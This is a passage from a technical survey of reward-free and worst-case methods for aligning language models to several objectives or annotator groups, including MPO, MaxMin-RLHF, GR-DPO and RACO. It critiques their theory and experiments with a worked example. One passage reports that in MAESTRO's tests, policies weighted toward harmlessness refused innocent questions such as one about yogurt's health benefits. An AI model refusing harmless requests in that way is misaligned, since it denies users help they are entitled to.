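As with per-response rules, the minimum needs only a common zero point, while other power means also need the value of C. Setting C = 0 is unsuitable for these other means because a policy that does worse than the base policy on one objective then has a negative average on that objective.

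The formula assumes that each π_i is optimal for its reward, but when DPO trains on real datasets, the implicit reward gaps can keep growing for as long as training continues. If one objective's policy trained for longer, its rewards could therefore seem larger, and the method would shift the weights in response to the training schedule.

### Several groups with different targets

In Xiong and Singh's multi-group setting, the groups share the same rewards, but each group has its own weights and exponent p, and therefore its own target set. Xiong and Singh consider two ways of combining these sets.

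*Consensus* looks for a policy whose average rewards lie in the overlap of all the sets. The sets always overlap, because high enough average rewards would satisfy every group, but there may be no policy that achieves them. In that case, the method gets as close to the overlap as possible, as it does with a single set.

The alternative is to minimise *malfare*, the counterpart of welfare for losses. Each group's loss is its distance from its own target set, and malfare combines the losses with a power mean whose exponent q is at least 1. A higher q gives more priority to the group furthest from its target. In each round, the weights come from adding up the groups' arrows. When q is above 2, longer arrows count for more than their length alone would imply.

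Group size matters when minimising malfare but not when seeking consensus. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, the best achievable averages add up to 5. Suppose two groups want average helpfulness of at least 3, and a third group of the same size wants average harmlessness of at least 3. Their targets overlap only where both averages are at least 3, which no policy can reach. The consensus solution is (2.5, 2.5), and it would be the same if only one group wanted helpfulness. Minimising malfare with q = 1 gives (3, 2), which fully satisfies the majority but leaves the third group further from its target. With q = 2 the result is (2.67, 2.33), and as q grows it approaches (2.5, 2.5).

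Consensus thus lets a very small group with an extreme target influence the policy as much as everyone else combined. Malfare avoids this when q is low, but the developer must then choose both q and the weight of each group.

### What the experiments tested

Xiong and Singh's test of the method with LLaMA2-7B was not reward-free. They trained the single-objective policies with PPO, which requires reward models, and combined them with MOD, the decoder that multiplies the policies' predictions token by token. In each of seven iterations, they scored 100 samples with explicit reward models to estimate the average rewards, then updated the weights.

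Xiong and Singh state in the abstract of the published paper that their framework "can be easily adapted to a reward-free algorithm". This is a claim about the theory, and no experiment in the paper supports it. Their summary for non-specialists describes the method as a way to combine reward models for separate objectives, which matches what they tested.

The experiments do support a different advantage, which is that a developer who already has the single-objective policies can change the rule by repeating only the search for weights. That search takes 700 responses (seven iterations of 100 samples) and no language model training. A method that trains on the combined reward has to train again whenever the exponent or the weights change.

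One comparison was with max-min training, which uses reinforcement learning to raise the lowest average reward. The table gives the lower of each method's two average rewards.

| Objectives | Max-min training | Projection method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and humour | 1.146 | 1.097 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.135 | 0.034 |

Max-min training did better on the first pair and the projection method on the second. The projection method did about as well overall without the retraining that max-min training needs, which is a good result, but the figures do not show that it reaches a better minimum. The figures also depend on the zero points of the reward models.

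The baseline that replaced negative scores with zero, described in the section on per-response rules, was also at a disadvantage because it applied the power mean to each response, while the distance from the target is calculated from averages. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against training on a combined reward.

With 100 samples, each estimated average has a standard error of about 0.12 under the uniform policy in the three-response example. When a policy is close to its target, noise of that size can determine the direction of the arrow. The noise also biases the estimate of the minimum downward. Both true averages are 2.33, but the lower of the two estimates is 2.24 on average, because the minimum is taken from whichever objective drew lower-scoring samples.

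*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of bias as the reason earlier policy-gradient methods for concave rules needed more samples than methods for a single reward. It uses multi-level Monte Carlo, which combines small batches with an occasional large one. This approximates the accuracy of large batches with a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with their size. Coming within ε of the best policy then takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The projection method also reduces noise by averaging over rounds, but its bound M/√T is still 0.38M after seven rounds, so good results at that point depend on the method converging faster than the bound guarantees.

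The experiments also do not show how much the search for weights helps with only two objectives. A developer could try eleven weightings in steps of 0.1, generate 100 responses for each, and apply any rule to the measured averages. That would take 1,100 responses instead of 700 and would show the whole range of trade-offs. With five objectives, the same grid has 1,001 weightings, so a search that follows the arrow would save far more responses.

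### Later work

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a later overview by Shapira, Xiong and Singh from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the projection method but no longer mentions a reward-free version. It also describes two projects on choosing the aggregation rule. One learns the weights from which objectives annotators choose to judge, assuming that people tend to comment on what matters to them. Another estimates how much data on past decisions a developer would need to learn the exponent and weights of a power mean.

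In a third project, Shapira and colleagues build a small portfolio of policies instead of committing to one rule. For any rule within a wide range, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best. People can then compare a few actual policies, which is easier than choosing an exponent in the abstract. Shapira and colleagues report an algorithm with guarantees and a heuristic for use when computing power is limited.

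*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) shares an acronym with the projection method but works differently. It treats the trade-off as a constrained optimisation problem and learns only from a fixed set of preferences. The result is provably Pareto-optimal. The language-model experiments used a very small model. Pareto optimality is a weaker goal than a max-min or Nash objective, since a policy can be Pareto-optimal while serving one objective very badly.

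## Worst-case alignment by mixing finished policies

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises the max-min objective using reinforcement learning and a separate reward model for each group. It is the usual baseline for later work. A 2025 method needs neither reward models nor reinforcement learning once a developer has a policy for each objective, but it changes what "worst off" means.

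### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's *alignment gap* as how far a policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective, measured with that group's reward. They prove a lower bound on this gap for policies trained on pooled comparisons. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the annotators falls.

In the three-response example, suppose 80% of annotators judge only helpfulness, 20% judge only harmlessness, and all pairs are equally common. Pooled DPO then leaves the majority with a gap of 0.17 and the minority with a gap of 1.55. The max-min policy for averages leaves both groups with a gap of 0.71.

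The theorem, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, is a good argument against pooling, but not for max-min in particular. A group loses something under any policy other than its own best one, so max-min only distributes the loss differently.

MaxMin-RLHF has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. The second trains the policy with PPO, at each step using the reward model of the group with the lowest average reward. Finding that group requires comparing averages from different reward models, but the annotators' comparisons do not determine the models' zero points.

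In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposing tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three pairs of groups. Judged by each group's preferences, the max-min policies beat the original model 54.5% to 60% of the time. Single-reward policies trained on the ten-to-one mix won 54% to 56% for the majorities but only 45% or 46% for the minorities. But the max-min policies were trained on equal-sized groups, and single-reward policies trained on the same equal mix won 52% to 56%. With 50 test prompts, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

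### From max-min to a product of policies

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mixing Preference Optimization, which starts from a finished policy π_i for each objective i. A developer can train these policies with DPO. The method first normalises each reward by replacing it with the implicit reward of π_i, which removes any prompt-dependent offset. It then looks for the policy that maximises the lowest average normalised reward, minus the KL penalty.

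The minimax theorem again lets an adversary choose the weights w_i first. The developer's best reply is the product of the single-objective policies, and its value is β times the average over prompts of log S(x,w), where

S(x,w) = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i).

The adversary picks the weights that make this average smallest. S contains only policy probabilities, so the developer can find both the weights and the policy without a reward model.

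S equals 1 when one policy has all the weight, and it is lower when the weight is spread over policies that disagree. In the three-response example, S is lowest at equal weights, where it is 0.49 and the resulting policy is again (0.384, 0.384, 0.233). The same weights apply to every prompt, so prompts on which the policies agree have little influence on the choice of weights.

### Smallest regret instead of highest reward

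As shown in the section on weighted sums, the RLHF objective for one reward equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π_i). Normalisation makes that constant zero for every objective, so by maximising the lowest value, MPO minimises the largest KL divergence from the mixed policy π to any single-objective policy π_i.

The quantity β KL(π‖π_i) is the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues define. MPO minimises the largest gap, whereas MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest reward. MPO's aim is closer to that of EM-DPO, which minimises the largest regret across annotator types, but MPO includes the KL penalty in the regret.

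These aims can lead to different policies. If every harmlessness reward in the example rises by 2 points, the harmlessness policy stays the same, so MPO keeps equal weights. Average helpfulness is then 2.38 and average harmlessness is 4.38. The max-min policy for the raw rewards instead gives 3.42 for both, as calculated earlier.

MPO can be used without knowing whether the higher rewards are real, but only because it treats the best achievable result on each objective as equally good, as the Tchebycheff rule does. It measures only what a group loses relative to its own best policy, so a group gets no priority for disliking every available answer.

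Wang and colleagues justify the normalisation differently. If one raw reward were lower than all the others on every response, it alone would determine the max-min policy. A normalised reward cannot be lower than another on every response, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. MPO gives weight to at least two policies unless all of them are identical. If one policy had all the weight, the mixture would equal that policy, so some other policy would be the furthest from the mixture and should have had weight.

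Wang and colleagues also say that the normalisation puts rewards on a shared scale, but the normalisation removes only the offset. Suppose the harmlessness rewards in the example double from (1, 4, 2) to (2, 8, 4), as they would if annotators chose more consistently. MPO partly compensates by raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.57, but the mixed policy still gives B, the refusal, 57% of the time instead of 38%. As with the projection method, longer DPO training of one specialist can have a similar effect.

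### Finding the weights

Computing S exactly would require a sum over all responses, so MPO estimates it from samples. The search starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and generate m responses from π_ref.
2. For each response, calculate the product of (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i) over the objectives. The average of these products estimates S.
3. Calculate how fast the logarithm of that average changes with each weight.
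4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × its rate of change), where η is the step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The rate of change for objective i is an estimate of the average of log(π_i/π_ref) under the current mixture. The procedure moves weight from objectives with a high average to those with a low average. It is a form of stochastic mirror descent and outputs the average of the weights over all steps.

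The algorithm as printed omits the division by π_ref in the second step, although the objective it is meant to minimise includes it. The omission makes no difference when π_ref is uniform. But if π_ref gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the correct weight on helpfulness is 0.61, and the printed version gives 0.97. The mixed policy then produces B 29% of the time instead of 74%. Implementations of MPO therefore need to restore the division.

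Let G(w) be the average of log S, w* the best weights and ŵ the weights the search returns. Wang and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected error satisfies

E[G(ŵ) − G(w*)] ≤ C/√T + Lσ²/m.

Here C depends on the step size, the size of the gradients and the number of objectives, σ² is the largest variance of the products in the second step, and L bounds the curvature of the logarithm. More steps reduce only the first term. The second term exists because the logarithm of an average over a few samples is biased, and only a larger m reduces it.

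The proof assumes that the variance and gradients are bounded. It also needs a finite L, which requires S to stay above some positive number a; L is then 1/a². Wang and colleagues say L is finite because S is positive, but that is not quite enough. If the specialists disagree so much that S falls to 0.01, L is 10,000.

A further theorem turns the error in the weights into an error in the policy. If ε is the bound above and K is the number of objectives, then

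KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ Γ√(2Kε/μ) + ε,

where π* is the ideal mixture and π̂ the one obtained. The constant μ comes from an assumption that G is steep wherever it is far from its minimum. Γ limits the average size of a response's log-probability under any specialist, which is large for long responses. With Γ = 100, three objectives and all other constants equal to 1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 would take more than 10¹³ steps even without sampling bias. The experiments used about 600 steps, so the theorem does not explain their accuracy.

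The number of samples required may be a bigger problem in practice. Responses drawn from π_ref have to represent the mixture, and the number needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence between the two. A divergence of 10 requires around 22,000 responses per prompt, whereas the experiments used 40.

### Results with two and three objectives

Wang and colleagues first trained LLaMA 3.2-3B to write film reviews that were positive and short. They used DPO to train a policy for each aim, and the search produced a weight of 0.386 for sentiment. On MPO's own objective, this mixture did better than six other weightings, the reference policy and a policy trained with RLHF on the pooled comparisons. That comparison mainly confirms that the search found good weights.

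They also scored responses to 400 prompts for sentiment and length. MPO balanced the two, while the pooled policy failed to write positive reviews. In the similar experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the pooled policy wrote positive reviews but ignored length. Pooling can therefore neglect either aim, depending on the data.

The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, again with DPO. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy with the reference policy on each objective. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives, in per cent and excluding ties.

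| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a weighted sum | 42.9 | 41.7 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Rewarded soups, equal weights | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Rewarded soups, MPO's weights | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both values of β. But an unchanged reference policy would score 50%, and at β = 0.1 every method scored below that on its worst objective. At β = 0.5, MPO was the only method to improve all three objectives. It won 54.9% on helpfulness, 53.1% on harmlessness and 57.1% on humour, while the specialists won 56.1%, 54.3% and 62.2% on their own objectives.

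Wang and colleagues also tested leaving out one specialist at a time at β = 0.5. Without the helpfulness policy, the average helpfulness reward fell from 0.05 to −0.11 standard deviations relative to the reference policy. Omitting the harmlessness or humour policy also brought the corresponding reward below zero. Each specialist therefore helps with its own objective, although MPO's gain in helpfulness is very small by this measure.

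The difference in results between MPO and MaxMin-RLHF may reflect the reward models as much as the method. The MaxMin-RLHF baseline used existing reward models, which Wang and colleagues rescaled to have the same mean and spread, while MPO's specialists learned from preference data. MPO also does not optimise the minimum win rate, so the table is evidence that central policies can work well but does not test the theory directly.

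The humour results are puzzling, and the humour scores deserve little trust. At β = 0.1, the weights were 0.44 for helpfulness, 0.55 for harmlessness and 0.01 for humour. A zero weight makes sense if the humour policy is closer to the mixture than the other two are. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the harmlessness policy already earned a high humour reward. However, the GPT judgements did not match that reward model. The harmlessness policy had a 46.3% win rate on humour and the helpfulness policy 39.1%, yet the mixture, made almost entirely of those two, won 54.1%. In one published example, GPT rated a bare refusal to discuss heavy drinking as the funnier answer.

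### What mixing costs

Wang and colleagues report that finding the weights took about 2.5 GPU hours, while training a policy with MaxMin-RLHF or RLHF on a weighted sum took about 10. The 2.5 hours exclude training the specialists, and the 10 exclude training reward models. The compute needed for the search grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives. A developer who adds an objective needs a new specialist and a new search.

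As with MOD, generating text with three policies of the same size takes about three times as much computation as with one. This extra computation cancels out the 7.5 GPU hours saved in training once the developer has generated as much text as a single policy could produce in 3.75 GPU hours. A widely used product would reach that point very quickly.

Memory is also a problem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though a smaller one if the specialists share most of their parameters. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so one copy of the model could serve all three specialists. Averaging the specialists' parameters with MPO's weights avoids the extra computation, but it lowered the minimum win rate by 0.9 points at β = 0.1 and 4.3 points at β = 0.5.

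### An adversary that chooses what to practise

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, also combines an adversary with mirror descent. It trains one steerable policy, and the adversary chooses the weightings used in training. The user states the weights in a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Because one model generates the text, MAESTRO avoids MPO's extra computation per token. However, it is not reward-free, since PPO trains the policy on the raw scores of fixed reward models.

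The adversary instead compares each response's score with those of the others in a batch of eight and averages σ(r − r′) over the comparisons, which gives an approximate rank between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to all of an objective's scores leaves these ranks unchanged. But the responses answer different prompts, so an offset that varies between prompts does not cancel. The two values of σ from each pair add up to 1, so the average rank on each objective is always 1/2. The adversary can therefore detect which weightings the policy performs badly on, but not whether it is bad at harmlessness overall.

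Lee and colleagues measured the weighted reward at each of eleven weightings on BeaverTails. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest value was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method. For humour and helpfulness, the values were 1.08 and 0.67. These figures depend on the reward models' zero points, since adding a constant to one objective could change which weighting has the lowest value. On a summarisation task, MAESTRO's lowest value was −0.28, compared with −0.18 for the best method. The objectives in that task barely conflict, so every weighting favours similar responses and an adversary has little to correct.

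Lee and colleagues also describe RMOD, a method that recalculates the worst-case weights at every decoding step. It does not train the reference policy, but it needs a learned value function for each objective to predict how good the finished response will be.

In MAESTRO's tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, dependence on reward scores led policies to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when the weights favoured harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate harmlessness model penalised them. The other methods that Lee and colleagues tested had the same flaw, and an adversary that only changes the weights cannot correct it.

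## Non-linear combination of losses and gradients

MPO and the projection method train a separate policy for each objective and combine the policies afterwards. A developer can instead train a single policy on all the comparisons, with a separate DPO loss for each objective or group, and combine the losses or their gradients. This requires no reward model, and only one model generates the text.

However, a group's DPO loss is low when the policy's implicit rewards predict the group's choices well, whether or not the group likes the policy's answers. A rule that acts on losses avoids the problem of unknown zero points, but it cannot identify the group with the lowest reward.

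### Weighted losses

The simplest combination is a weighted sum of the losses. This is the same as running ordinary DPO on a pooled dataset in which each objective supplies a share of the comparisons equal to its weight, so it averages sigmoids.

Many datasets contain only one label per objective for each pair of responses. If two objectives with weights w and 1 − w favour different responses, the weighted loss for that pair is lowest at an implicit reward gap of log(w/(1 − w)). At w = 0.8 the gap is 1.39, however much the responses differ on either objective.

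*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) varies the weights during training. It adds the name of a dimension, such as helpfulness or correctness, and a score to the prompt. It then computes a loss like DPO's, but with the average log-probability per token in place of the implicit reward, so it needs no reference policy. It draws each dimension's weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the model's token probabilities, then normalises the weights. Dimensions on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight, which is roughly the opposite of protecting the worst dimension. The effect is small, since mean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 produce weights that differ by only about 10%.

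The published algorithm also uses the same chosen response for every dimension, so preferences within a pair never conflict across dimensions. Liu and colleagues report a 28.5% improvement over earlier methods, but their main benchmarks measure general instruction following. The method trains without a reward model, but it uses GPT-4 scores to build the data, so it is not strictly reward-free.

### The largest group loss

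GR-DPO, which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimises the largest DPO loss of any group:

min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g contains the comparisons made by group g. As with max-min on rewards, an adversary can choose weights for the groups, but here it favours groups with high losses. Each training step has three parts:

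1. Pick a group with probability proportional to its number of comparisons, N_g, and draw one of those comparisons.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η ℓ N/N_g), where ℓ is the DPO loss on that comparison, η is a step size and N is the total number of comparisons. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on ℓ, scaled by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often. The multiplications accumulate, so a group's weight depends on its total loss over training. The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign from ℓ. Implementations need to restore it, because both updates would be reversed without it.

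If training changes only the model's final layer, the loss is convex. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in this case, the parameters averaged over T steps have a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the minimum. They also describe a version that minimises a mixture of the average loss and the worst-group loss, for developers who find the pure worst case too conservative.

In the three-response example, GR-DPO with a shared prompt gives the same policy as pooled DPO, so C, the partial answer, still gets only 27%. The two objectives are mirror images, so their losses are equal at the pooled optimum and the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing the weights.

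### When the prompt names the group

GR-DPO normally adds the group's name or index to the prompt instead of using a shared prompt, so the model can condition its response on the group. In the example, a flexible model could then return A for the helpfulness group and B for the harmlessness group, each 84% of the time. Each group would get its own best policy, so there would be no trade-off between groups for the aggregation to resolve.

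Ramesh and colleagues claim that the GR-DPO loss also follows from a max-min objective for rewards (Proposition 2). They start with the policy that maximises the RLHF objective of the worst-off group, and show that the usual formula, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, gives such a policy. This is correct, but only because each group has its own prompts, which allows one policy to be optimal for every group. If the groups shared a prompt, the formula would give a different policy for each group, and the developer would need a compromise such as the product of policies.

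The proof then substitutes this formula into the loss for fitting rewards. The proposition refers to the ordinary loss, but the proof uses the largest group loss, which introduces the maximum in GR-DPO. Substituting the formula into the ordinary loss gives ordinary DPO. The proposition therefore does not show that minimising the worst loss helps the group with the worst reward.

GR-DPO can still be useful when groups compete for a model's limited capacity, or when one group has little data. Ramesh and colleagues first tested it on a simulated problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons. Over 20 runs, GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than DPO and a lower worst-group reward error, which is the true reward lost by taking the action the policy ranks highest. Weighting the groups by the inverse of their size did almost as well as GR-DPO when the groups differed mainly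 in size, but much worse when they also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn.

The test with real opinions used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, the most popular answer was the chosen response and a random other answer was the rejected one. The test replaced the DPO loss with the Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) loss, which penalises the squared difference between the policy's log-ratio gap and a fixed target of 1/(2β). The target prevents the gap from growing without limit when one response always wins.

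Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO. It gave most weight to the two countries whose answers the model had ordered least accurately before preference training. These results show that the model predicted opinions more evenly, but not that people in the worst-served country would prefer its answers. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

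### Noisy labels attract the weight

A high loss can mean that the policy serves a group badly, or just that the group's labels are hard to predict. Suppose two groups compare the same two responses and both prefer the first one. Members of the consistent group choose it 95% of the time, and members of the noisy group 60% of the time. If a group chooses the first response with probability p, its loss cannot fall below

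−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is 0.20 for the consistent group and 0.67 for the noisy group. Even if both groups are at their minimum, the adversary keeps shifting weight to the noisy group. With a step size of 0.1 and average losses of these sizes, 100 updates for each group would give the noisy group more than 99% of the weight.

If the groups share a prompt, this changes the policy. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimises the largest loss gives the first response 60% of the time, which is optimal for the noisy group.

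| Training aim | Share of the first response |
|---|---|
| Smallest worst-group loss | 60% |
| Pooled DPO | 78% |
| Best policy for the average reward | 84% |

The noisy group has the higher loss, but its alignment gap, the shortfall from its own best RLHF objective, is zero, while the consistent group's gap is 0.56. The adversary therefore gives more weight to the group that already has its ideal policy. If the groups preferred different responses, minimising the largest loss would make the two responses equally likely, however strong the preferences were, because the two losses are equal only when the responses have the same implicit reward.

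Naming the group in the prompt removes the conflict but can leave the consistent group undertrained. A flexible model can reach a loss of 0.67 for the noisy group, and the largest loss then cannot fall any further. The consistent group's loss only has to stay below 0.67, which it would even if the policy gave that group its preferred response just 52% of the time. Further training for the consistent group would therefore not improve the objective.

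The survey experiment avoided this problem because its labels always favoured the most popular answer. Real annotators are less predictable, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. Switching to IPO does not help either, because its minimum loss is proportional to 4p(1 − p), which is 0.19 for the consistent group and 0.96 for the noisy one.

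One remedy, used in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), is to limit how far the adversary can move the group weights from the groups' shares of the data. With two equal groups and a limit of 0.2, neither weight can exceed 0.7, and the first response in the example gets 70.5%. The method also guards against changes in the prompts and against wrong labels. A second adversary can flip a fraction ρ of the labels, which adds ρ times the implicit reward gap to the loss of each correctly ordered pair. This discourages very large gaps, but the group weights still depend on losses that noise can inflate.

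A developer could instead subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss and minimise the largest difference. Training a separate DPO policy for each group would estimate the lowest achievable losses without a reward model. In the example, the policy that minimises the largest difference gives the first response about 80% of the time.

### Changing the direction of each step

A gradient step that lowers a weighted loss can still raise the loss of one objective. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this conflict with a method called RACO. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one network on several tasks.

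Let g_i be the gradient of the DPO loss for objective i, and let g₀ be their weighted sum with the user's weights w_i. CAGrad considers every step within a distance c‖g₀‖ of the ordinary one, where c is between 0 and 1. It picks the step that most improves whichever objective improves least. In RACO, each update works as follows:

1. Find the weights p_i, summing to 1, that minimise G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ p_i g_i.
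2. Reduce any p_i that exceeds w_i to w_i, and recalculate G.
3. Add to g₀ a correction of length c‖g₀‖ in the direction of G, and step against the result.

The second part is new. Without it, the correction can favour an objective the user gave little weight. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two objectives that disagree about every pair and have user weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad's first correction gives the less important objective a weight of 0.69. RACO caps this weight at 0.05.

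| Method | Weighted loss after 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The paper proves that, with two objectives, the cap never weakens the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at a given step compared with CAGrad, and often strengthens it. In the example, though, plain gradient descent ends with the lowest weighted loss, 0.20. This is the lowest possible value, because conflicting labels with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 act like a single label that is right 95% of the time. RACO's early lead probably comes largely from its longer step, since the first correction points almost exactly along g₀.

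The main theorem is that any point to which RACO converges is a *critical point* of the weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Such a point is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change in the parameters lowers every loss to first order. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss leads to points with the same properties. RACO therefore changes the training path but still aggregates the losses as a weighted sum. The path can matter for a neural network because its loss may have many critical points and training usually stops before reaching one. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

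In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries that were both good and short. The objectives favoured different summaries in 60% of the 92,858 pairs. For each objective, they measured the average of σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) on held-out pairs. RACO achieved better trade-offs than AMoPO or a weighted loss, and often improved both objectives where those methods improved one at the expense of the other.

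If the objectives disagree about a pair, their two scores on this measure always add up to 1, so no method can raise both. Any joint improvement must come from pairs on which the objectives agree. RACO apparently learned more from those pairs, which suggests that it optimised better rather than settling conflicts more fairly.

Results on BeaverTails were mixed. RACO generally achieved better trade-offs as measured by the dataset's reward models. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 as a judge that prioritised harmlessness, on models trained with equal weights. RACO won 47% to 71% of these comparisons with the other two methods across four models, and less than half in three of the eight cases. The published percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons per case, which would mean a standard error of about four percentage points. The researchers chose c separately for different models, from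 0.4 to 0.8, so a developer has an extra setting to tune.

### A common direction without weights

Some gradient methods do not require the user to choose weights. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds non-negative coefficients c_i, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient Σ c_i g_i as short as possible. Unless this combination is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. If four objectives resemble helpfulness and one is harmlessness, equal weights would let the four similar objectives outweigh harmlessness. With MGDA, however, adding exact copies of an objective does not change the combined gradient.

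MGDA has a bias towards objectives with small gradients, so an objective that is almost finished can bring training to a halt. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, address this by dividing each gradient by its loss when calculating the coefficients:

minimise ‖Σ c_i g_i/L_i‖.

The method then applies the coefficients to the original gradients. The ratio L_i/‖g_i‖ roughly estimates how far an objective is from its optimum, so objectives that seem further away get more weight. In a test problem with two losses that reach zero at the same point, the method needed 265 steps. Weighting by the worst loss took 823, equal weights took 1,201, and MGDA got stuck.

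Applying the coefficients to the original gradients may give a step that no longer lowers every loss. For example, let the losses be 3 and 1 and their gradients (3, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Dividing each gradient by its loss gives two vectors of length 1, so each coefficient is 1/2. The combined original gradient is (1.1, 0.3), and a small step against it raises the second loss. This is much less of a problem when the losses are nearly equal, as they are at the start of DPO training.

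The distance estimate also assumes that every loss can fall to about zero. In the example with a shared prompt, the noisy group's loss has a minimum of 0.67, which it reaches when the first response's share is 60%. Its gradient is zero there, so the shortest combination of the gradients gives all the weight to the noisy group, and training stops. Any share from 60% to 95% is Pareto-optimal for the two losses. Starting from 50%, the method stops at 60% because it reaches that share first, so the starting point determines the compromise.

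Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the methods on UltraFeedback, using its separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, both overall and for the objective on which each policy did worst.

| Method | Gemma-2-2b-it, overall | Gemma, worst objective | Qwen2.5-0.5B, overall | Qwen, worst objective |
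|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | 5.6 | −59.4 | −57.1 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 14.4 | 4.7 | −60.1 | −56.8 |
| Worst-loss weighting | 15.3 | 5.3 | −60.9 | −57.7 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −57.4 |
| DPO on the total rating | 14.6 | 4.7 | −62.3 | −58.8 |
| No preference training | 13.8 | 4.7 | −64.1 | −61.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled had the best overall result for both models, and on Gemma it was the only method with a statistically significant overall improvement. But the differences were small. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled won 56.3% of comparisons, equal weights won 55.7%, and the model without preference training won 55.3%. Worst-loss weighting barely changed the result on the worst objective compared with equal weights, raising it by 0.1 points on Gemma and lowering it by 0.3 on Qwen.

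The four objectives overlap heavily, so they are a weak test of methods for resolving conflict. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains when objectives conflict more, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do.

### Floors instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to set a minimum level for harmlessness than to choose its weight. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* maximises one primary objective, minus a KL penalty, subject to a minimum level for each of the other objectives.

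For each objective, the method replaces the reward with the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to one from a *behaviour policy*, which represents the responses in the dataset. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and prompt-dependent offsets do not affect them. They also do not require a reward function to exist, so annotators' preferences can be cyclical.

In the three-response example with a uniform behaviour policy, the probabilities are as follows.

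| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on helpfulness | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Wins on harmlessness | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Suppose helpfulness is the primary objective and harmlessness has a floor of 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives A 55% of the time, B 45% of the time and C never. The floor applies to the average, so refusals can make up for harmful answers.

Whether a policy meets the floor also depends on the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy always gave A, a policy that always gave A would meet the floor. Win probabilities also understate extreme harm. If A's harmlessness reward fell from 1 to −99, A's chance of winning against the uniform behaviour policy would fall only from 0.27 to 0.17.

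To solve the problem, the method gives each floor a multiplier λ_k, which rises when the policy is below the floor. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((P(x,y) + Σ_k λ_k Q_k(x,y))/τ),

where P is the win probability on the primary objective, Q_k is the win probability on objective k, and τ plays the role of β. This is the formula for a weighted sum once more, with win probabilities in place of rewards and weights that training has to find. The method does not use a DPO loss to train the final policy. It imitates responses from the reference policy and gives more weight to those that the formula favours. The whole procedure is reward-free.

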